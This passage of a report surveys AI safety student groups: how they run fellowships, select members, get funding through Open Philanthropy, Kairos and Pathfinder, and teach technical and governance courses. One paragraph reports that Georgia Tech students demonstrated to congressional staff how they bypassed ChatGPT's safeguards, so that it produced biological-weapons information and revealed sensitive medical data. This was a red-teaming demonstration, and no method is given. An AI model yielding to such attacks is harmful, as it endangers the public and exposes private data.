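The 2024 votes came closer to Oxford's order. Organizers favoured research projects after the introduction, though only by 7 to 5, and opposed requiring hands-on work during it. Some had set coding exercises as homework and seen low completion rates. Some argued that university laboratories often give undergraduates a better start in research than a club can, unless the club has very skilled graduate students. Organizers agreed more widely that groups should generally send members to outside mentoring programmes such as MATS or SPAR, and concentrate on activities that only a local group can run. Commenting on Yixiong and Parv's post, however, a University of Chicago organizer argued that clubs could give beginners a first project, because SPAR had become so competitive that it would probably reject a first-year student with no research experience.

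Later attempts suggest the sceptics had a point. At Georgia Tech, organizers sorted fellowship graduates into teams and mentored six projects themselves. They expected only two to produce something publishable, and both had taken much longer than planned. In Vancouver, an optional project during the reading break produced nothing, and two people came to a short hackathon the week before finals. Lucy and Josh's successors plan to build a project into each programme instead, with ideas prepared in advance.

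Coding courses had more varied results. Georgia Tech set up groups to work through ARENA, a demanding public curriculum in alignment engineering, with mentoring on request. Of about 40 participants, only two still worked with the group afterwards, and the organizers replaced the course with self-contained workshops of two or three hours. Vancouver used the same curriculum and lost few of its 15 participants over seven weeks. They met in person for four hours every Thursday evening, with dinner and a doctoral student to answer questions. The comparison fits the 2024 organizers' view that such courses need skilled, closely involved staff, though the Vancouver facilitator attributed the good attendance mostly to luck. Participants got only halfway through the first chapter, and the facilitator would have preferred eight hours on a Saturday or Sunday, similar to the long sessions that organizers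 had backed by 6 to 2.

Most groups would find it hard to copy Berkeley's club in full. Its members put in nearly four times as many hours a week as Vancouver's coding course required, and its 7% admission rate is only practical with a very large number of applicants. At that rate, Vancouver would have admitted four of the 58 people who applied for its first introductory programme.

### Whom to admit

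Organizers voted 9 to 2 that groups should be selective about who joins their introductory fellowships. They qualified this in the discussion, assuming that the group had plenty of applicants and preferring a threshold for skills and motivation to a fixed acceptance rate. They also liked applications that took at least 15 minutes, since these discourage people who would soon drop out.

Some of the best evidence on selection comes from Yale's EA club, once among the few groups to recommend a selective fellowship. Its organizers noticed that a couple of people who had only just got in later became extremely engaged. In *Yale EA's Fellowship Application Scores were not Predictive of Eventual Engagement* (2021), McCurdy and Woodside therefore checked whether interview scores predicted engagement. For four rounds of the fellowship in 2019 and 2020, they ranked participants by interview score and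 by how involved they became, from dropping out to becoming the club's president. They compared the two rankings using Spearman's rho, which is 1 if the rankings match exactly, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The four results were −0.23, 0.10, 0.01 and −0.07.

They withdrew their advice and began admitting everyone who met a basic standard, guaranteeing a later place to anyone they couldn't fit in. They reasoned that turning away a future leader was worse than having a few uncommitted people in a cohort.

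Commenters pointed out that the club could measure engagement only among people it had admitted, who were mostly the high scorers. Even if scores didn't predict engagement within that group, they could still help in choosing among all applicants. McCurdy and Woodside replied that in the two spring rounds they had admitted most of the people they interviewed, so the scores covered a wider range. But the cohorts were tiny. Combining the four confidence intervals they gave in the comments puts the correlation anywhere from about −0.35 to 0.3, so the scores may have been useless or modestly helpful.

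The EA club at the London School of Economics did a similar analysis and found one selection method that seemed to work. Because it had too many applicants for individual interviews, it put them in groups of four to six to discuss an article and estimate the number of piano tuners in London. Scores from these sessions predicted how well people later contributed to the fellowship's discussions. Most of what the club looked for in written applications, including altruism and academic promise, had no significant relationship with overall performance. It makes sense to test people on what they will be doing, but facilitators gave both the interview and the discussion scores, so a good first impression could have influenced the discussion scores. The sample was also small again.

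Neither club was an AI safety group, but their fellowships had much the same format. Georgia Tech's organizers came to a similar view of their own admissions, calling selection "noisy", meaning that chance plays a large part in it. They missed several strong applicants in autumn 2025 because they had too few places, and they now advise groups to run more fellowships if there are enough promising people.

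Their figures also show how much a group's selectivity depends on demand. They accepted about a third of applicants that autumn and 77% the following spring, so the group crossed the 50% line within a year. The shortage of places mainly affected undergraduates. In the autumn technical programme they accepted 27% of undergraduates and half of graduate students, compared with 76% and 80% in spring.

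The case for broad entry is strongest if organizers use the fellowship itself to select people. Yixiong and Parv described Georgia Tech's as having "high recall and low precision", meaning that it reaches nearly everyone who will later matter to the group, along with many who won't. Watching participants for six weeks is surely a more reliable way to find out who is committed than reading a form. The main drawback is the demand on facilitators' time, and a group with few good facilitators may have to turn people away.

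Whom a group should recruit also depends on how soon powerful AI will arrive. *The short timelines strategy for AI safety university groups* favours selective programmes for graduate students and skilled researchers who could contribute within two or three years, because AI may soon automate most work that can be done remotely. In that case, many first-year students would finish their training too late to help. Yixiong and Parv also wanted more graduate students, but thought first-years were worth recruiting in large numbers because they are still deciding what to do and can help run the group for longer. A commenter on the 2025 recommendations doubted that graduate students had such an advantage even over two years, arguing that people with little experience in AI safety have often done some of its best work. Graduate students are also hard to recruit, one of the points on which the 2024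 organizers were most confident.

### How the playbook travels

New organizers usually learn from existing ones. Lucy and Josh decided to found their group after meeting other organizers at a workshop in California. They chose their programmes based on mentors' advice, other groups' examples and their facilitators' preferences, and later thought they should have decided more carefully. They have since published their own session plans for others to copy.

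Whole formats spread this way. At Columbia, CAIAC's *Technical Fellowship* describes an eight-week reading group offered every semester and summer, with dinner and no work outside meetings. The format is Harvard's, and so is some of the wording. Both CAIAC and Harvard's AISST tell applicants that "Past intro fellows have primarily been" undergraduate, master's and graduate students. In Oxford, OAISI's *AI Safety Fellowship HT25*, from early 2025, also put all the reading in the session, but it ran for six weeks. Everyone studied the fundamentals in the first half, then chose a technical or governance track for the second.

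Support organizations pass on the same advice. Kairos' *AI Safety Groups Resource Center* has articles on strategy and logistics, some adapted from work by Nikola Jurković of Harvard's group. An earlier version from the Centre for Effective Altruism also drew on his articles. Pathfinder's mentors and AI Safety Collab's shared course spread the advice further. A founder in a city with no other AI safety organization can therefore start with methods that the Harvard and MIT groups worked out through a term of mistakes.

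Agreement among organizers is weaker evidence if they learned from the same few people. Some of the nine who voted for reading in the session may have compared it with homework in their own groups. Others may have tried only reading in the session, because a mentor or a Harvard post recommended it, and their votes would add little to the evidence from Harvard.

Many of Georgia Tech's fellows in 2025–26 stopped doing the required readings, and the organizers are now considering longer sessions with time to do the reading, as other groups had recommended.

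## Who pays for and advises the groups: grant and programme records

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, has been the groups' largest source of money for dinners, rooms, printing and retreats. But organizers have had to apply to three different organizations since 2022, and their sources of advice have changed too. One of the earliest sources of advice was AI Safety Hub, a small organization that worked with founders.

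| Period | Who handled most applications for money | Who ran the main advice programmes |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2022 | Centre for Effective Altruism | EA Cambridge and AI Safety Hub |
| Mid-2022 to autumn 2024 | Open Philanthropy | AI Safety Hub, then the Centre for Effective Altruism |
| Autumn 2024 to July 2025 | Open Philanthropy | Kairos |
| Since July 2025 | Kairos | Kairos |

Grant records are good evidence of who paid, how much and for what purpose, but they don't show whether a group would have done the same things without the money.

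### Help for founders in 2022

A founder in 2022 had to get help from several organizations. EA Cambridge supplied the curriculum and could help find facilitators, and the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) paid for snacks and books. *AI safety university groups*, the guide by the organizer who counted the groups that year, directed readers to AI Safety Hub for advice. AI Safety Hub offered calls and introductions to other organizers, and the guide also mentioned possible help from operations assistants.

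Open Philanthropy gave AI Safety Hub two grants totalling $203,959 to set itself up and hire contractors. The Hub's director, Julia Karbing, held a Century Fellowship, an Open Philanthropy award for people early in their careers. Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety Hub Safety Labs* records a later grant of £37,359 for matching students with research mentors rather than advising organizers.

### How much student organizers earned

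In mid-2022 Open Philanthropy took over most of the funding from CEA. Bergal and Zabel announced its University Organizer Fellowship, which covered group expenses and paid organizers for their time. It was open to groups focused on effective altruism, longtermism or rationality as well as AI safety.

A July 2023 Washington Post article, carried in the Anchorage Daily News, made the fellowship widely known. According to the article, an undergraduate leader could receive up to $80,000 a year, plus $14,500 towards health insurance and $100,000 a year for the group's expenses.

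An early version of Open Philanthropy's fellowship page listed pay of $45,000 to $80,000 a year for American undergraduates working full time, and proportionally less for part-time work. Only full-time fellows got money for health insurance, which the page put at $14,050. Open Philanthropy said that most of its grants went to people working 15 hours a week or less. If full time means 40 hours a week, someone working 15 hours a week all year would have received about $17,000 to $30,000.

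The newspaper's $100,000 figure is harder to trace. The fellowship page listed $2,000 to $40,000 a year as the common range for group expenses, but Open Philanthropy's Century Fellowship automatically offered $100,000 a year for expenses to fellows who supported student groups. The newspaper may have combined the two programmes, or it may have known of an unusually large grant.

By late 2024 the fellowship quoted part-time undergraduates an hourly rate instead, $21 to $27 in the United States and £15 to £19 in Britain. The old full-time range works out to about $22 to $38 an hour, so the top US rate had fallen by about $11. At the new US rates, a student working 15 hours a week for 30 weeks of term would earn roughly $9,500 to $12,000. Fellows could spend up to a tenth of their paid time on their own learning, such as reading machine learning papers.

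By April 2024, Open Philanthropy had recommended about $5.87 million for the fellows. Its list of places has about 120 entries, from Yale to Lupane State University in Zimbabwe. That is roughly $50,000 per entry over about two years, though several universities appear twice under different names. The amount that went to AI safety can't be calculated, because the total includes EA groups and only one entry, AI Safety Groningen, names an AI safety group.

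### Mentoring moves from CEA to Kairos

While Open Philanthropy provided funding, CEA did much of the mentoring. CEA's Organizer Support Program paired people running EA groups with experienced organizers, and from autumn 2023 CEA tried the same for AI safety groups. After two semesters, CEA advertised for a co-founder to help Agustín Covarrubias turn this work into a separate organization.

CEA thought it had largely achieved its goals but that AI safety groups needed more specialized and consistent help. These groups had mostly copied EA groups, but not everything that worked for EA groups worked for them. A separate organization could also appeal to organizers who had no connection with EA. The project did not yet have guaranteed funding, so CEA offered to pay the co-founder until July, when it would know whether the project would be funded. The pay would probably be $50 to $80 an hour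 for someone in the United States.

The result was Kairos, which Covarrubias and Topaz (2024) announced in *Introducing Kairos* on 25 October 2024. Kairos took over the mentoring and ran it as the Fieldbuilder Support Program. A mentor helped each organizer write a plan for the semester over three weeks, and most pairs then kept working together until the semester ended. Kairos says the programme eventually supported organizers at more than 35 universities.

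Open Philanthropy paid for much of this too. Good Ventures, the foundation that makes many of the grants Open Philanthropy recommends, lists $886,285 for Kairos to provide advice, workshops, residencies and mentoring for AI safety groups. Longterm Wiki's *Grant* entry records another $195,000 in general support in June 2025. Until that summer, students had to apply to Open Philanthropy even for small expenses such as pizza.

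### The end of undergraduate stipends

*Upcoming changes to Open Philanthropy's university group funding* (Rose, 10 December 2024) announced that undergraduates could no longer apply for stipends after the end of that month. Existing grants would generally last until the end of the academic year. EA groups would return to CEA for funding, while Open Philanthropy would continue to pay for AI safety groups' food, events and retreats.

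Rose originally announced the end of stipends for all student organizers. In January, Rose corrected the post to say that graduate students could still receive them, because paying graduate students is less unusual and their time is on average more valuable elsewhere. Non-students could also still get funding to organize full time.

Rose called the decision difficult, and Open Philanthropy's own surveys contained evidence for and against it. Organizers with stipends said the money made them more motivated and effective and led them to work more hours. The average effect was "not enormous", but some could not have organized at all without it. But organizers also said that other students often took a mildly to moderately negative view of the stipends, or that they themselves were reluctant to mention being paid. Rose thought students who were already discussing unconventional ideas shouldn't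 have to defend their pay as well.

Habryka, a commenter, objected that giving up cost-effective grants to look frugal wastes money. Habryka argued that organizers who could previously have said they were paid because it was worth it would now have to explain that paying them was worth it but looked bad. David T, another commenter, replied that paid organizers can do more work than volunteers without being better value for money. David T also argued that nearly every other student society uses volunteers for the same tasks, and that a club that asks people to be altruistic may be less persuasive if its leaders are paid.

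The surveys can't settle this because they relied on what organizers said about their own pay, and Rose reported no comparison with unpaid organizers. A commenter called Jason said that without stipends, students who need to earn money may be unable to organize, and so miss experience that helps people get jobs in the field. Jason suggested keeping stipends for students with financial need, at normal campus wages.

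This seems the strongest objection, because it doesn't depend on paid students working harder. A student who organized for ten hours a week over a 15-week semester would have earned about $3,200 to $4,100 at the last advertised rates. A student with a campus job may not be able to give it up. Small need-based stipends would also be easier to defend to other students than the amounts reported in the newspaper.

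### How Pathfinder works

In July 2025 Open Philanthropy closed its university programme and gave Kairos responsibility for funding most AI safety groups. It had wanted to hand over small grants of this kind to another organization but had seen no clear candidate until then. It also thought organizers benefited from more active support than its own staff had given them.

Kairos combined the money with its mentoring to create Pathfinder, which Covarrubias and Topaz (2025) announced on 22 July in *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship*. Kairos said that funding levels would stay about the same and the standard for acceptance broadly similar. Undergraduates still got no stipends.

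Applicants must help lead a group or plan to found one, and know enough to explain the main risks to a beginner, according to *Start an AI safety group with the Pathfinder Fellowship*. They can be anywhere in the world, and each organizer applies separately. The autumn 2026 form, Kairos' *Apply for Pathfinder Fall '26!*, took about an hour and included recorded answers to two short questions. Kairos makes most decisions without a call. Applications closed on 28 July, Kairos promised decisions by 3 August, and the programme began on 7 August.

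Kairos then matches each successful applicant with a mentor, who has typically organized a group for at least a year. They have a one-hour call each week for three weeks, then monthly or bimonthly calls for the rest of the semester. In 2025, mentors received $100 for the first three calls and $300 for continuing, according to Kairos' *Apply as a Mentor*.

Each group gets $500 to start. At $10 a head, that would buy a weekly dinner for a cohort of eight for six weeks, about the length of a short introductory fellowship. For more money, the organizer drafts a budget with the mentor's help, and Kairos bases its funding on it.

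Groups usually receive the money on a card with a spending limit. Most are not legal entities, and registering as a university club doesn't make them one. Kairos therefore works with the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a nonprofit that acts as fiscal sponsor, letting groups receive and spend money under its legal status. A group that is already a legal entity gets a grant instead.

Under the old fellowship, organizers typically received grants in their own bank accounts. The card spares them a tax problem and makes spending easier to track. No one has to trust a founder to hold several thousand dollars of the group's money in a personal account, either.

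Graduate students can also apply for a stipend. When Pathfinder began, Kairos hadn't decided how to pay them but said BERI might employ them or hire them as contractors. A later form included a question about how many graduate organizers would spend at least 15 hours a week on the group, not counting research.

Experienced organizers who don't want a mentor can apply for a separate Support Grant, though most must have completed Pathfinder or its predecessor. In *Pathfinder Support Grants*, Kairos promised a decision within a month, at any time of year. But its spring 2026 form, *Apply for a Pathfinder Support Grant*, said Kairos would process applications by 2 February if they were submitted by 23 November. That could be too late for a January club fair, which the form gave as an example of why a group might need money early.

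The form also asks applicants for permission to share their details with organizations that are recruiting, though refusing doesn't affect the application. Kairos therefore gets to know promising organizers as potential employees in the field as well as applicants for funding.

### From 65 fellows to over 100

Kairos reported that Pathfinder had 65 fellows at 51 universities in 11 countries in autumn 2025. In 2026 Kairos said it had grown from 15 organizers a semester to more than 100, but did not give the number of universities or countries. *Head of Talent Operations*, a Kairos job advertisement from earlier that year, still mentioned "65+" organizers, so the larger figure probably refers to the autumn 2026 round.

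If each university still has about 1.3 fellows, 100 fellows would come from almost 80 universities. This fits Kairos' statement in its September 2026 advertisement, *Head of Groups*, that it now provides most of the support AI safety university groups get.

Kairos's budget for groups has grown faster. In autumn 2025 Kairos reported more than $1.4 million in grants to groups. A year later it had $9.5 million for them over the next two years, presumably from the $50 million Coefficient Giving had given it for all its programmes over the same period. The $9.5 million for AI safety groups alone is more than the University Organizer Fellowship recommended for groups of every kind in roughly its first two years.

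Split evenly among 100 groups over two years, $9.5 million would be $47,500 per group each year, more than the old fellowship's usual maximum for expenses. Many groups will probably get much less, because Kairos also wants to start new groups, hire full-time organizers for whole regions and let leading organizers spend time with other groups. It was recruiting a head of groups at a salary of $140,000 to $270,000, depending partly on location.

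Kairos gave two main reasons for expanding. Many more people were applying to its programmes, and it thought its most promising participants were now contributing to the field within five to nine months, rather than the one to three years it had once estimated. The shorter time is Kairos' own estimate for a group it selected, roughly the top 30% in Pathfinder's case, and does not show that Pathfinder caused the change.

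### Direct grants and regional support

The largest groups have been funded in other ways. Good Ventures lists a $227,000 grant to UC Berkeley for its student group's education, research and policy work. The university receives the money, so the funding doesn't depend on a student's bank account or on BERI. The grant is more than four times the average per place under the old fellowship, though the two may cover different lengths of time.

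The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, which has a $1.17 million grant, gives the Harvard and MIT groups much of the support that Kairos provides remotely. Because its staff are in the same city, they can also find an office, hire people who aren't students and keep projects going during exams, which a mentor on a monthly call can't do. This approach is hard to repeat elsewhere because few cities have two groups of that size so close together.

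Kairos' planned regional organizers could bring some of these advantages to smaller groups. Each organizer would serve several campuses, so each group would cost less to support than in Boston but would also get less of the organizer's time.

### Searching for founders

Pathfinder can only help people who apply. Chin and Rodskog pointed out that a student at a university without a group must learn about AI safety, discover that support exists, and decide to start a group alone. In July 2026, with funding from Kairos, they started the AI Safety Seeding Initiative to look for students who could start a group but hadn't considered it or had been put off.

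The team looks for possible founders on LinkedIn, Twitter, Reddit and in AI safety chat groups, and asks its contacts for names. It also asks for introductions to students who don't want to found anything, because they may know a possible founder or be able to post on a campus mailing list. The team then holds a 20-minute call with each possible founder about their concern about AI, knowledge of the field, initiative and free time.

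Organizers who seem suitable get help finding co-organizers, building a website, planning the first semester and applying to Pathfinder. The team may give a few particularly promising groups more advice in the autumn or do some of their organizing. One adviser, Tzu Kit Chan, had already helped start or mentored more than 50 groups.

The University of Pennsylvania was an early success. In August, two students about to begin their second year announced that they were restarting its lapsed group and had places on Pathfinder. One of them, Hazem, thanked the initiative for pushing them to begin, but also thanked people at EA conferences who had told them to do it. Pennsylvania was a favourable place to restart a group because it had an active EA club and a research centre on trustworthy AI, and the students could recover the old group's accounts. Hazem had tried to find founders for EA groups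 at four other nearby colleges but found none.

### One original funder

The founder of a new group may now deal with the Seeding Initiative, then Kairos, then BERI, but Coefficient Giving provides most of the funding for the first two. It also funded AI Safety Hub in 2022. Having several organizations means more people judge which groups to help, but it offers little protection if Coefficient Giving withdraws its support.

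A single decision to end undergraduate stipends cut off undergraduates on every campus from the main source of pay, though Rose acknowledged that other funders might see things differently. Kairos could also make groups more alike without intending to. It trains the organizers, chooses their mentors and approves their budgets, so an unusual group that doesn't convince Kairos has fewer other places to seek support.

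The case for central support is that founding a group is hard, and much of the difficulty is the same everywhere. The two main difficulties Chin and Rodskog name are the fear of becoming the AI safety person on campus, usually with nobody else to help, and the time it takes. A mentor can help with the fear, and Pathfinder also saves founders some time because they no longer have to find a curriculum, a funder and an adviser separately.

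But most of the hours remain, and undergraduates now work them unpaid. Kairos' regional organizers and the Seeding Initiative's offer to do some of the work would both reduce those hours. The same funder would then, in effect, be paying outsiders for some of the work it used to pay undergraduates to do.

Some organizers are sure the support was decisive. João, at the Fundação Getulio Vargas in Brazil, believed the group there wouldn't exist without it, according to a testimonial Pathfinder uses to attract applicants. But programmes choose satisfied participants to quote, and students started groups at Oxford, Harvard and elsewhere before any of the current programmes existed. A better test would compare applicants who narrowly got into Pathfinder with those who narrowly missed out, by counting how many in each set were running a group a year later.

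Kairos's rapid growth is another risk. It grew from three staff in January 2026 to 12 later that year, and was aiming for 18 by year's end. Commenters on its funding announcement generally admired the team, but one worried that it was taking on too many new projects at once, and another warned about growing too quickly. Its $50 million lasts two years. After that, the groups will again depend on a decision by Coefficient Giving unless Kairos has found other funders.

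## Technical and governance work: what programmes and syllabuses show

In spring 2022, the organizer who counted 16 active groups knew of nine places where a group had just run the technical version of AGI Safety Fundamentals: Cambridge, Georgia Tech, Harvard, MIT, Northwestern, Oxford, Stanford, Virginia and Mila in Montreal. Only a handful of groups had a governance programme. The imbalance continued that autumn, when the Harvard and MIT groups enrolled about 130 people in their introductory fellowship and 15 in their governance fellowships.

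An organizer at the University of Southern California wrote in a comment on *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* that every member of the group there was stronger in technical subjects than in philosophy, politics or economics. The organizer considered governance important and didn't want the whole field to be technical, but said that recruiting non-technical students and running a track for them would take time that could go to existing members.

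Groups attracted technical students partly because they advertised mostly to computer science and mathematics students. A guide for other organizers by HAIST, as the Harvard group was then called, describes its introductory fellowship as meant for highly talented technical students. Organizers who recruit this way will find few members who want to study policy, even if many students at a nearby law school do.

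The Southern California group has also tried teaching technical and governance work in one curriculum. It warned participants who already knew a lot about one that the other might interest them less.

### Ten groups compared

The table below covers ten universities. Each entry gives the latest year for which the group, its university, its funder or its forum profile publicly described the activity. "Undated" means the description has no date, and a dash means unknown, not absent.

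A governance introduction has to be a separate course or track, not a single policy session in a technical course. Engineering training means teaching members to write machine learning code. Research projects count only if the group organizes them. Contact with lawmakers includes meetings with their staff and formal submissions to government.

| University | Technical introduction | Governance introduction | Engineering training | Research projects | Contact with lawmakers |
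|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 2023 | – | – | – | – |
| Berkeley | Undated | 2025 | – | 2024 | – |
| MIT | 2026 | Uses Harvard's, 2026 | 2026 | 2022 | – |
| Harvard | 2026 | 2026 | 2023 | 2022 | – |
| Brown | 2024 | 2026 | – | – | – |
| Georgia Tech | 2026 | 2026 | 2026 | 2026 | 2025 |
| Virginia | 2026 | 2026 | – | 2026 | – |
| Oxford | 2025 | 2025 | 2026 | 2025 | – |
| Cambridge | 2025 | 2025 | 2025 | 2025 | – |
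| ETH Zurich | Undated | – | – | Undated | – |

Governance courses have become common. At least six of the nine places that ran the technical course in spring 2022 have since offered their own governance course or track. Five are in the table, and the sixth is Northwestern (AI Safety & Governance student group at NU, *Winter 2026 AI Governance Fellowship*, 2026). The entries for Stanford and ETH Zurich are too old or too vague to show whether those groups are exceptions.

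Programmes listed in the same row can differ greatly in size. The Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative accepted about 58 people for its technical fellowship in autumn 2025 and 22 for its policy fellowship. In spring it accepted 68 and 21, so policy had about a quarter of the places over the year. Policy also received fewer applications, with 94 of 244 in autumn and 27 of 115 in spring.

A list of programmes also does not show how members spend their time. A Berkeley research project required eight to ten hours a week in 2024, while a typical policy meeting takes two hours. A group could run one technical course and one governance course and its members could still spend most of their time on technical work.

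Smaller British groups have also divided their teaching between technical work and governance. In spring 2026 NAISI, at Nottingham, had one organizer for its technical stream and one for governance. BAISC, at Bristol, has a policy reading group, but both sources it credits for its sessions are technical: BlueDot's alignment course and ARENA, the public engineering curriculum.

### A technical and a governance syllabus, week by week

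MAIA's summer 2026 syllabus at MIT and the autumn 2025 policy syllabus from BAIST (2025), Brown University's group, are about the same length. The only work either group sets outside meetings is MIT's self-paced introduction to machine learning.

| Week | MIT, technical | Brown, governance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Machine learning (self-paced) | Foundations |
| 1 | Trends and timelines | Introduction to machine learning |
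| 2 | Outer alignment | Overview of risks from advanced AI |
| 3 | Inner alignment | Safety standards and regulations |
| 4 | Threat models | The AI policy toolkit |
| 5 | Control and scalable oversight | Compute governance |
| 6 | Interpretability and evaluations | Regulation in the US and abroad |
| 7 | Governance and liability | Other proposals, next steps and careers |
| 8 | Research and careers | – |

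MIT's fellows spend two weeks on how an AI system could come to pursue the wrong goal, then a week on the harm that could follow, from cyberwarfare to a gradual loss of human influence. The next two weeks cover possible remedies. One is debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a person judges between them. Another is weak-to-strong generalization, which tests whether a weaker model can usefully train a stronger one.

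Brown's students cover the risks in one session and spend most of the remaining weeks on what governments could do. One topic is compute governance, which means using control over advanced chips to influence who can train powerful models. MIT also covers compute governance, but in the same week as all its other policy topics.

The technical and policy courses each give about one week to the other's subject. Policy students need some machine learning early on, because they can't judge a rule about training runs without knowing what a training run is, but technical students can leave policy until nearly the end. *Spring 2025, 8 Week Curriculum* (2025), a technical syllabus that doesn't name its group, covers policy in the final week, along with model evaluations and careers. The required policy reading is a 15-minute primer on safety standards and a long list of regulatory practices, while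 the week on interpretability has 95 minutes of required reading.

Harvard's group, AISST, separates technical and governance work most sharply. It expects its technical fellows to know about neural networks and how developers train them, and leaves the governance implications to its policy programme, though students may take both. In the third week of an undated spring policy syllabus, fellows spend 55 minutes on a paper about regulating the most advanced models, with a break for discussion, and 15 minutes on part of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The fourth week covers audits and tests for dangerous capabilities, which are also part of many technical courses.

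The two kinds of course also share some introductory material. Harvard's policy fellows and the students following the unnamed group's technical syllabus all watch at least part of the same video about neural networks and read Ajeya Cotra's 20-minute essay on why alignment might be hard. A student who later changes track therefore already knows the basic argument for concern.

### How syllabuses spread between campuses

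BASIS, the Berkeley group, acknowledges that its autumn 2025 policy syllabus comes from Harvard's, with additions by its own leaders. The four readings for the first week match those in Harvard's undated spring syllabus, down to the advice to watch only the first 12.5 minutes of the neural network video. The first three readings for the second week are also the same, including the page numbers.

Berkeley replaced Cotra's essay with an international scientific report on AI safety and a research paper on the same problem as the essay. It also added an opening session on the difference between AI safety and AI security, with no required reading.

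The summer 2025 syllabus from Harvard's AISST (2025) cut a 21-minute reading on AI and national security to its five-minute executive summary and added a 2024 analysis of whether AI developers can keep scaling up their models until 2030. Berkeley's syllabus for the following autumn still had the full security reading and lacked the scaling analysis, so its organizers had apparently worked from an older copy of Harvard's syllabus.

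This is a particular problem for governance courses, because an election can make the readings out of date. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025. Harvard dropped the order itself from its summer syllabus but kept an article explaining it, perhaps as background. A group that copied the older version without checking it could end up teaching the order as current policy.

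Copying is just as common in technical courses. TAISI (2025), in Toronto, describes its autumn curriculum as almost a copy of BlueDot's alignment course. AI Safety UCI, at the University of California, Irvine, introduced its spring 2026 programme in largely the same words that BAIST (2024) used at Brown. Groups copy each other's publicity too. Parts of the *Policy Fellowship* page from CAIAC, at Columbia, match Harvard's nearly word for word.

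However, a copied course can change quickly. Brown's autumn 2025 policy programme had two session titles identical to Harvard's and a third that was nearly identical. None of the three remained by spring 2026. The new outline from BAIST (2026) has sessions on the European Union and China, on the Middle East and North Africa, and on a topic chosen by a guest.

The programme's stated purpose also changed. In autumn it focused on safety and preventing catastrophes, and aimed to prepare students to begin a career in AI safety. In spring it focused on safety, regulation and current geopolitics, and aimed to help students develop a critical perspective and prepare for careers after Brown. The spring version is closer to a general course on AI policy.

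### Virginia's change from "Safety" to "Security"

The University of Virginia's group, VAISI, has changed its name from the Virginia AI Safety Initiative to the Virginia AI Security Initiative. In August 2026 its website's title used the new name, but the description still used the old one.

The group gives no reason on its homepage. Security usually means protection against deliberate attack, while safety more broadly means preventing harm, including accidents. But the group hasn't obviously narrowed its subject. It still warns of existential risks on its homepage, and it was recruiting for introductory fellowships in AI safety and AI policy.

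Governments had made similar changes. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Axios' *UK renames AI Safety Institute* (2025) reports that Peter Kyle, the minister responsible, said it would concentrate on the most serious risks and national security. The American AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where some MIT AI Alignment alumni now work. Virginia's organizers may have wanted a name that would appeal to national security employers in nearby Washington, but there is no direct evidence of this.

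### Georgia Tech's mixed programme in 2024–25

Georgia Tech's group started the year with a technical fellowship adapted from BlueDot's course but no policy equivalent. Yixiong and Parv report more than 160 applications and 16 cohorts over the year. By the following summer, the group had added a governance working group, which grew out of opportunities that arose that year.

From late March, fellows could join small groups working through ARENA. Eight signed up, and most planned to become full-time AI safety researchers. Attendance at online meetings was a constant problem, so the organizers planned to hold in-person meetings with food the following term.

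Research had been harder to offer. Until April, only the most involved members, mostly organizers, had done any. No professor at Georgia Tech was actively interested in AI safety, and the mentoring programme SPAR, which the group had helped build, quickly filled up. In April the organizers tried having professors set the direction and experienced organizers manage the projects. More than 30 students responded, and six projects ran over the summer.

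The governance work began with a technical demonstration. In February 2025, members went to Washington for an exhibition organized with the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group. In front of congressional staff, they bypassed ChatGPT's safeguards and made it produce information about biological weapons and reveal sensitive medical data. Their skill at attacking a model gave them something to show people who write laws that a reading group on legislation would not have given them.

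The group then answered two federal requests for information, which invite public comment on plans the government is preparing. These were for the national AI action plan and a strategy for AI research. The organizers advertised for researchers, chose about 12 members, and wrote the responses in roughly three weeks of what they called "panicked meetings and writing". Public policy students and faculty took part directly for the first time, and this team became the governance working group.

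Yixiong and Parv recommend such responses as a low-effort way to interest people on campus and produce a document the group can use later. They also thought publicizing the Washington trip had made the group more credible at Georgia Tech and renewed interest in governance. They report these benefits to the group but no sign that either response changed a federal plan or that the demonstration affected a bill. With so many other submissions, a response's influence would be hard to detect.

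Other events reached people outside the technical fellowship. The group adapted a tabletop exercise about advanced AI for faculty and staff without a technical background. It was one of the few activities to attract senior faculty, though they found its premises ridiculous. Members also spoke at an open-source software conference on campus, where they argued against releasing the most advanced models for anyone to download. Someone later called the talk "provocative", but the organizers found most listeners surprisingly receptive.

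By 2025–26 the group had a separate policy fellowship and had helped organize another trip to Washington.

### Arguments for each kind of work

Technical training appeals to students partly because it teaches skills that employers want, even outside AI safety. The bootcamp that MIT's group runs with the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative requires only Python and introductory linear algebra. It aims to teach students to reproduce machine learning papers, which gives those who finish something concrete to show an employer. One of the Harvard and MIT organizers warned in the comments on *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* that some students might go on to help make AI more capable.

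The shortage of mentors is also a reason for a campus group to keep working on technical research. If professors aren't interested, students have nowhere else at their university to start, and the group may be able to get professors involved. In 2025–26 Georgia Tech's organizers met about eight professors they hadn't worked with before. The meetings led to several projects, and at least six professors verbally committed to contribute to a research centre for AI safety. Glenn Matlin, a doctoral student at Georgia Tech, has recruited many of the group's undergraduates for research projects. He told the university's news service that the group was "like a third lab".

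But the same shortage limits how many students can do technical work. Groups that can't find mentors might do better to add a policy course, although that also needs people who know the subject. Columbia's policy facilitators, for instance, have academic or professional experience in AI governance.

Students can take part in governance work sooner than in technical work. Yixiong and Parv estimated that even a good first-year student would need at least two years to learn the technical skills for a job in industry. Their team answered two federal consultations in about three weeks. If Congress or a state legislature is considering a bill this year, students who understand it can write to legislators or publish an analysis before the vote, though there is no guarantee that anyone will listen.

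Policy courses reach students whom technical ones leave out. According to AISST's *Introductory AI Policy Fellowship* page, past participants came from Harvard's law, business and public policy schools as well as from technical doctoral programmes. They discuss topics including whether to pause AI development and how far the United States should cooperate with China on safety. Yale Daily News reported that Yale's policy club had admitted more than 40 students to a six-week course designed especially for people without technical backgrounds. Many of them may one day work in government or law, and could not have joined a fellowship that required knowledge of reinforcement learning.

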